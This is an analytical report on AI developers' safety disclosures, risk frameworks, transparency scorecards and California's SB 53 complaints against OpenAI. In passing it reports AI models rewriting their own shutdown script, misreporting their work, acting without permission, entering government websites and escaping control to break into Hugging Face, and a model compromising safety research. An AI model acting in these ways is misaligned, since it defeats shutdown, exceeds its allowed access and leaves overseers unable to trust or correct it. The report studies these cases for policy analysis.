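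Outside testers also can't report what a developer knew before release or why it decided to go ahead. DeepSeek may have known a good deal, since Digitimes, citing a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, says the company quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek did not disclose the evaluation's scope or date.

### Chinese rules and DeepSeek's new policy

A Chinese developer with no English system card may still have reported to its government. China requires companies to file AI services that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". By April 2025 the registry held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms and was growing by 250 to 300 a month, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarised a research paper. The authorities publish lists of approvals but give rejected applicants little explanation. Because the duty to file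 depends on a service's influence on the public, officials may not see tests for biological weapons risks. It is also unclear how the rules apply to open-source developers.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, which included red teaming and transparency about what their models can do. A month later DeepSeek released R1 with almost no safety results, so the commitments seem to have had as little immediate effect on DeepSeek as the Seoul commitments had on xAI.

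Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, told Digitimes that American firms publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. Experts in the same article said that Chinese firms keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. If so, the theory of unravelling fails in China not only because buyers are inattentive but also because publishing a risk report may itself look like bad news. Government policy does not determine whether these firms should publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both openness and "security and controllability", and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

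By late 2026 Chinese developers were reporting more. Free Systems, which turns model cards into trading cards for comparison, lists cards for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the company's future model cards must state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. DeepSeek does not promise to release its full analysis for the most capable models.

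The policy came about a week after Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, reported that in tests, a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Those filters run on the provider's servers and don't come with downloaded weights, so DeepSeek now says it will test models without the filters before any open release.

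DeepSeek sorts each model into a tier by comparing it with other companies' models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
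| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety |

This makes DeepSeek's caution depend on what its competitors release. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on hacking and DeepSeek has a model that scores 60, which puts it in L2. If a rival then releases the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model falls to L1, even though it is as dangerous as before. The reasoning is sensible, since withholding a weaker model does little good once attackers can download a stronger one. But a single careless release can lower the requirements for every developer that uses such a rule.

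### Meta reports more, not less

Meta signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. The model card for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, described tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks in a few paragraphs but gave no scores, so outsiders could not check Meta's conclusions.

A year later Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI programme. Meta said publicly that it had evaluated the model extensively before deployment, Fortune (2026) reported. It also published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which runs to about 160 pages and covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control and the evidence behind the decision to launch. Meta found the remaining risks acceptable for use within its own assistant, Meta AI. This standard is easier to meet than it was for Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download, because Meta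 can monitor its own service and change the safeguards.

Meta also wrote a separate report on Contemplating, a version in which several agents work on a question together. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* compares it to other companies' "extreme reasoning" modes and concludes that it stays within the same risk levels as the ordinary model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro that spring without such a report. In July, Meta (2026) disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta said it was releasing the model because the safeguards reduced the risk. Free Systems lists three more Meta cards from August and September.

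Meta wrote that it was publishing the reports to show how it was meeting its own framework, including "where our evaluations fell short". It did not mention competitors or the law. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Muse Spark came out, so Meta had to publish something, but it could presumably have complied in far fewer pages. Pressure from Europe is a less likely explanation, since Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Meta was also trying to re-establish itself as a frontier developer, and by 2026 such companies were expected to publish long safety reports.

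### Did the silence spread?

DeepSeek's example may have influenced other developers in 2025, but a common cause is at least as plausible. All of them were releasing models faster, and the Trump administration had just dropped its predecessor's approach to AI. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek's influence. After R1, OpenAI was late with its card for Deep Research in February, Google released a model without a report in March, Meta released one with a thin card and OpenAI one with no card in April, and Grok 4 followed in July. But none of these companies cited DeepSeek when explaining itself.

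Later events count against the idea that one developer's silence simply spreads to others. By November 2025, Google and xAI were publishing model cards for their flagship models on release day, and OpenAI was reporting even on a modest update, although SB 53 had been signed but was not yet in force. In July 2025, Boaz Barak had named DeepSeek among the companies that usually publish safety reports. That was generous to DeepSeek, but it suggests that people at rival companies did not see it as a precedent for silence.

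Safeguards are a different matter, because some companies have written their competitors' conduct into their own policies.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, in the second version of its safety framework. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

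- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment";
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

None of this lets OpenAI stop reporting. In a separate section, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results in each risk category and the reasoning behind major deployments, whatever competitors do. It can redact or summarise these disclosures, but a rival's failure to publish is not a valid reason to do so. Using the clause would require OpenAI to disclose more.

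A rival's weak safeguards could also influence OpenAI's less visibly, without anyone formally invoking the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" among other factors. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this factor tipped the decision.

Fortune (2025) quoted critics on the new framework, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

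### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". That version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

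The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide standards, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

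- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay as needed to get one.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will "meet or exceed" their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but "will not necessarily delay".

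OpenAI's clause allows it to become less strict when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's commitments oblige it to be stricter when it is far ahead or its rivals are careful. The two policies may have similar results in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. None of the commitments to delay would then apply, although Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case.

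A developer's silence can also affect the second commitment, which applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about "all" relevant competitors. A developer that publishes no safety report supplies none, so one such company at the frontier could stop the commitment from applying, even if its safeguards were excellent.

Anthropic's own reporting has no such condition. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, separate from its system cards. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose the same danger, it must publish how it compared itself with them. If that argument is a major part of its justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

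### Whether such clauses are a good idea

Anthropic defends its revision as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The revision can also be defended as candid, since a company that would abandon an absolute promise under pressure does better to publish the conditions beforehand, so that others can check whether they have been met.

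The argument is fairly strong for misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. It is weaker for accidents. If a company's agent might break into other people's systems, a rival's equally unreliable agent adds to the danger and does not excuse the company.

The argument against a rule like OpenAI's is that one company's weak safeguards can lead several others to weaken theirs. If three companies have safeguards rated 10, 8 and 6, and a fourth releases an equally capable model rated 2, each of the three could drop to just above 2 and still be "more protective" than the fourth. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges its own contribution and can reasonably call it small when a less protected model is already available. Together, the three reductions could increase risk substantially. Companies also have to judge a competitor's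 safeguards from outside, and they have an obvious interest in finding them weak.

Promises that depend on what other developers do may also set a worse example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This seems the more serious problem for now. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because it expected defections, before any had forced it to.

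### Restraint in autumn 2026

There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has invoked these provisions. OpenAI could not do so in secret without breaking its own conditions.

In September 2026 OpenAI did roughly the opposite, abandoning the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

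OpenAI did not make this decision conditional on its rivals, which is some evidence that a company can hold back alone. But it may have had other reasons, since an agent that misreports its own work is a bad product and the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Sam Altman and other industry leaders were also already calling for a slowdown, so OpenAI could expect some other developers to hold back too. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Restraint may also spread from one developer to another, though Anthropic has not said that it was following OpenAI.

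Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices, and pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within "scope and authorisation". A system card would normally explain this, but OpenAI was not expected to publish one for a model it had judged too unsafe to release.

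## Public scorecards and whether companies responded to them

Ranking companies is one of the easiest sanctions for outsiders to impose. A few researchers can score what the companies have published and give the results to journalists, without needing a law or control over an app store. A low score may embarrass a company in front of customers and recruits, and employees who want the company to publish more can cite it to their managers. But ranking works as a sanction only if companies care enough about their scores to change what they do.

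### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They applied these to all 16 signatories, counting only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, which is not very high for yes-or-no questions. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording.

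The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple was the last to sign, so it had less time to publish evidence than the others.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference. The text lists the company among 11 that scored zero, but the detailed tables give it full marks.

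A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, which doesn't show that the company did nothing. Companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and some have good reasons not to, so the 17% is weak evidence of how well they guard their weights. This limitation matters much less for public reporting, because a company that tests a model and publishes nothing has still failed to report.

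The seven reporting indicators are capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

| Company | Indicators met | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | None |
| Amazon, Google | 6 | Adversarial testing |
| IBM, Nvidia | 6 | Safety evaluations |
| OpenAI | 5 | Limitations, appropriate uses |
| Meta | 5 | Societal risks, adversarial testing |
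| Microsoft | 5 | Safety evaluations, societal risks |
| Cohere | 5 | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Salesforce, Stability AI | 4 | Safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Adobe, Inflection | 3 | The same three, and appropriate uses |
| Palantir, Scale AI | 3 | The same three, and limitations |
| Apple | 1 | Everything except capabilities |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI had the best overall score but ranked in the middle on reporting, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to who publishes the most about safety.

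The scoring was also fairly generous. Amazon earned its point for safety evaluations by reporting that it had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a detailed account would have earned the same point. Google scored well, meeting six of the seven reporting indicators, but less than three months after the cut-off it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Since there has been only one round of scoring, the study can't show whether any company responded to it.

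### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is better suited to that question because researchers based mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published it three times. "Foundation model" is their term for a large, general-purpose model that other products build on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out 100 yes-or-no indicators covering training data, computing power, the model itself and how people use it, with the stated aim of encouraging developers to share more. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both this index and the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.

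The scores below are out of 100. Those for individual companies are taken or calculated from the changes reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
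| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that companies respond to being scored. The indicators were the same in both years, but the researchers changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for what ten companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which could include information not yet public, and 14 companies submitted them. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, enough to account for most of the 21-point rise. Some also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers' questions.

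The index got companies to disclose information, but most of it concerned the people who produce training data, the computing power used and the enforcement of usage rules. Several companies gained points just by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create data. The public can learn little from these disclosures about whether a model is dangerous.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents it as a loss of transparency, while acknowledging that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only 9 were identical, and some of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

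Participation also fell, from 74% of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Those six averaged 25, while the seven that submitted reports averaged 54. The submitters' average is only slightly below the 2024 average of 58, when every scored company had submitted a report, though it would be 47 without IBM's 95. Much of the apparent fall in scores therefore reflects which companies took part and what the researchers asked.

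Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It described how it detected and punished misuse in its GPT-4 system card, but wrote much less about this in its o3 card. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers were now scoring a model whose weights the company kept private.

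Few of the 100 indicators cover the main contents of a system card. One that does awards a point for testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it, and Google did not earn it for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's overall score of 35 understates its safety reporting, because it met 60% of the risk indicators, the same as Anthropic. Google and Meta met 20%, and xAI met none.

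### Who responds to a ranking

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished near the middle in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking mostly puts pressure on companies near the bottom, and only if they mind being there.

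A company can also avoid being scored by declining to take part, as Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia did in 2025. One unnamed company argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

That excuse seems inconsistent with the results. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Together with Amazon, the other business-focused developer, they averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask what went into it. This suggests that customers' questions may do more for transparency than the embarrassment of a low public ranking, although there were only four business-focused companies and Amazon scored only 39.

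### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. For the latest edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The top three companies on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard all did better on information sharing than in any other area. Anthropic got a B+ for it and the other two got a B−, but none of the three got more than a D+ for preparing for threats to humanity's survival.

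Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said of the 2024 index that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum (*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). Press coverage of the index can still shame companies. A December 2025 headline named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible on existential safety (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*).

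The following seven months were a rough test of whether such publicity works. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while xAI's and DeepSeek's fell from D to F. All three had received the same bad publicity, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Meta also had other reasons to improve, including SB 53. Small changes in grade may mean little, since panel members choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

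A ranking also does little to restrain companies that all back away from their commitments at the same time. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Anthropic still ranked first, and its grade didn't change.

### Trackers that check particular promises

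Some watchdogs check whether a company did what it said it would do. The Midas Project did this when xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework, and AI Lab Watch did so when xAI violated the finished framework. A company can dispute a grade more easily than it can dispute a missed deadline or a score above its own published limit.

These findings were specific, but xAI took another three months to publish the framework. The Midas Project has since made legal allegations against OpenAI under California's law.

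Free Systems runs a tracker with entries for 28 models from nine developers, including nine models from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, and invites readers to look for gaps in the safety evidence. But the tracker collects published cards, so it doesn't show which models were released without one. xAI's only entry is for Grok 4.6, for example, and readers would need a separate list of xAI's releases to know what was missing.

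### Why page counts mislead

Length is the easiest thing to compare. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, about four times as many as OpenAI's 77 for GPT-5.6 and twelve times as many as Google's 26 for Gemini 3. These figures are a poor measure of how much each company disclosed, as a wider comparison shows:

| Report | Pages | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
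| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 | About 119 pages are on alignment alone |
| Muse Spark | About 160 | Meta wrote a separate report on the multi-agent version |
| GPT-5.6 | 77 | The card covers three models |
| Gemini 3 | 26 | Google published both a model card and a safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Grok 4.5 | 22 | Only about eight pages are on safety and cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | Google refers readers to an earlier card in nine places |

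Counting words would remove differences in layout but not the other problems. Free Systems gives a total of 28,000 words for the GPT-6 Astra card, but that doesn't show how many of them report new safety results. Reviewers also don't seem to reward length for its own sake. Meta published its long Muse Spark report before the AI Safety Index's cut-off but got a D+ for information sharing, well below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That grade covers ten indicators, though, and a longer safety report might not affect most of them.

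It would be more useful to check whether a model card includes specific information, such as whether an attacker can hijack the model through an email. The Grok 4.20 card includes this, but the Grok 4.5 card doesn't.

### What a 319-page card can leave out

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't use.

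Anthropic had also stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores better than it should. It still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, so a reader who compared Anthropic only with its rivals would miss that it had become less open.

The researchers' most serious complaint is about results that Anthropic did publish but, according to Simula, reported quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking hidden malicious instructions and at handling the risk of self-harm. The researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so they don't think the problem is limited to Anthropic.

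Anthropic would get full credit for these disclosures on a yes-or-no scorecard, because it published the results. Only a reader with time and expertise would notice that the summary was more favorable than the evidence. Fewer people will read a longer card that closely, so a company that wanted to hide a bad result without omitting it could put it in the middle of 300 pages.

### What would show that a score caused a change

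An improvement in a company's score is weak evidence by itself that the company responded to the scorecard, because laws, competitors and new managers can also cause improvements. The evidence is stronger if the company publishes something it had kept private, soon after the scorers asked for it, when no law required it. It would be stronger still if similar companies that nobody had scored did not make the same change.

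The new disclosures of 2024 meet most of these conditions, as do some disclosures about model security. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject at the end of 2024. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protected their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say that the index led some companies to make new disclosures. Wang's study and the index cover different companies and use different criteria, so the increase doesn't exactly measure the index's effect.

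Most of these examples involve companies that had agreed to work with the researchers. There is no comparable case of a frontier developer publishing a missing system card because of a low score.

The AI Safety Index offers a way to look for a company's response, because the institute published specific recommendations for each company in July 2026. For example, it asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and xAI to test whether its models can do AI research. If xAI published such a test before the next edition, and neither California nor the EU had required it, it would be reasonable to give the index some of the credit. An internal email or a statement from an employee could show more directly whether the index influenced the decision.

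## California's law and the complaints against OpenAI

When xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework in 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could do little more than publicise it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group can now accuse a company of breaking the law. It has twice accused OpenAI of doing so. The state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, but under older laws.

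### What SB 53 requires

California lawmakers wanted to strengthen a norm that only some companies followed. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The bill made the frameworks compulsory but let the companies decide most of what went into them. A California State Assembly analysis called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

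The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
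|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing misleading about compliance with the framework |
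| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | The same |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Maximum fine | None in the law's penalty clause | $1 million per violation |

Under California's law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

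Developers must publish the release report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The voluntary commitments had no such deadline. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

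The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The company sets the thresholds itself and can change them, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Outsiders often can't see whether a company is following its framework, so the law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the state.

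New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Which lapses the law would catch

Google's defence that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental would probably fail under SB 53. The law counts a model as deployed when a company makes it available to a third party for use. It makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but that exception would be hard to apply to a release to hundreds of millions of people.

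OpenAI's old argument that a model was "not a frontier model" would now depend on how much computing power the company had used. That is a firmer test than the company's own opinion, but developers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders may be unable to check it. The law would not cover a developer that reached the frontier with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first report is due by January 2027.

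Companies will probably still be able to release Pro versions without separate reports. The law defines a frontier model by its training, so running the same weights several times in parallel probably doesn't create a new one. The Seoul commitments were broader because they also covered systems. The law also requires each company's framework to explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

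SpaceXAI may have broken the deadline in July 2026, when it released Grok 4.5 six days before the date on the model's card. The release was a violation only if the model exceeded the computing threshold and the company had not posted the required details elsewhere. There is no public sign that California has pursued the matter.

A fine can make up for inattentive customers, as the worked example of unravelling shows. In that example, publishing a report costs *c*, a share *s* of buyers notices, and firms below a quality of *t* stay silent. If silence also brings an expected fine *f*, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, the cut-off becomes

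*t* = 2(*c* − *f*)/*s*.

With *c* = 20 and half of buyers attentive, firms below 80 stay silent. An expected fine of 10 lowers that cut-off to 40. If the expected fine exceeds *c*, every firm publishes, even if no buyers are attentive.

The actual ceiling of $1 million may be too low to have that effect. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and delaying a flagship model could easily cost more. The law doesn't say whether each day of lateness is a separate violation. A fine for publishing nothing also gives a company no reason to publish more than the minimum.

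### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The safeguards in question protect against misalignment, for example a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what triggers them:

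| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are required | When a model is High in cybersecurity | When a model is High in cybersecurity and can also work on its own for long periods |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed them | Yes, because OpenAI rated it High | No, because it lacked that long-range autonomy |

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card, where it wrote that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

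Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this conclusion, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

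The Midas Project has the stronger case on procedure. OpenAI could have amended the framework and published its reasons, which SB 53 expressly allows. Instead it explained the condition in a card released with the model, so anyone relying on the framework learned of OpenAI's interpretation only after the company had made its decision. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

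Ambiguity in the framework might not excuse OpenAI in court, either. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements a company made reasonably and in good faith, but its requirement to comply with the framework does not. A judge would still have to decide what the framework meant, and could treat an honest misreading as a minor violation, since the fine depends on severity.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has not announced any case over the model since then.

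### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. It says OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it needs.

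OpenAI then published three system cards without any tiers, for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that each omission broke the law, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explained how the company's practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this account, the newer framework describes what OpenAI already does, and the assessments in the cards are enough.

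That defence is plausible for two of the four risks, biology and cybersecurity. For these, the High and Critical ratings in the cards gave readers roughly the same information as a tier would have, on a different scale. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI could not have been covering that risk under another name. The cards discuss misaligned behaviour and how hard the models are to monitor, but give no overall judgement of how serious the risk of losing control is, and that judgement is supposed to determine the safeguards.

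If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its duty to follow its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it seems to have broken its duty to publish, because a large developer's release report must summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI's best defence may be that the law requires only "summaries" and doesn't define the word. For the GPT-5.6 preview, which was open only to approved users, OpenAI might also argue that it gave them access mainly to evaluate the model.

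This complaint seems stronger than the February one because it needs less interpretation. Anyone can check whether a card lists a tier, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depends on what a condition means and on a capability that OpenAI can't measure directly.

The fines would still be small. Three violations would cost at most $3 million. If a court counted each of the four missing tiers on each card separately, the maximum would be $12 million.

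California has not publicly taken up the complaint. In late September, its attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in a different investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, which could include SB 53.

### Why the state sued under older laws

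That investigation concerned a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

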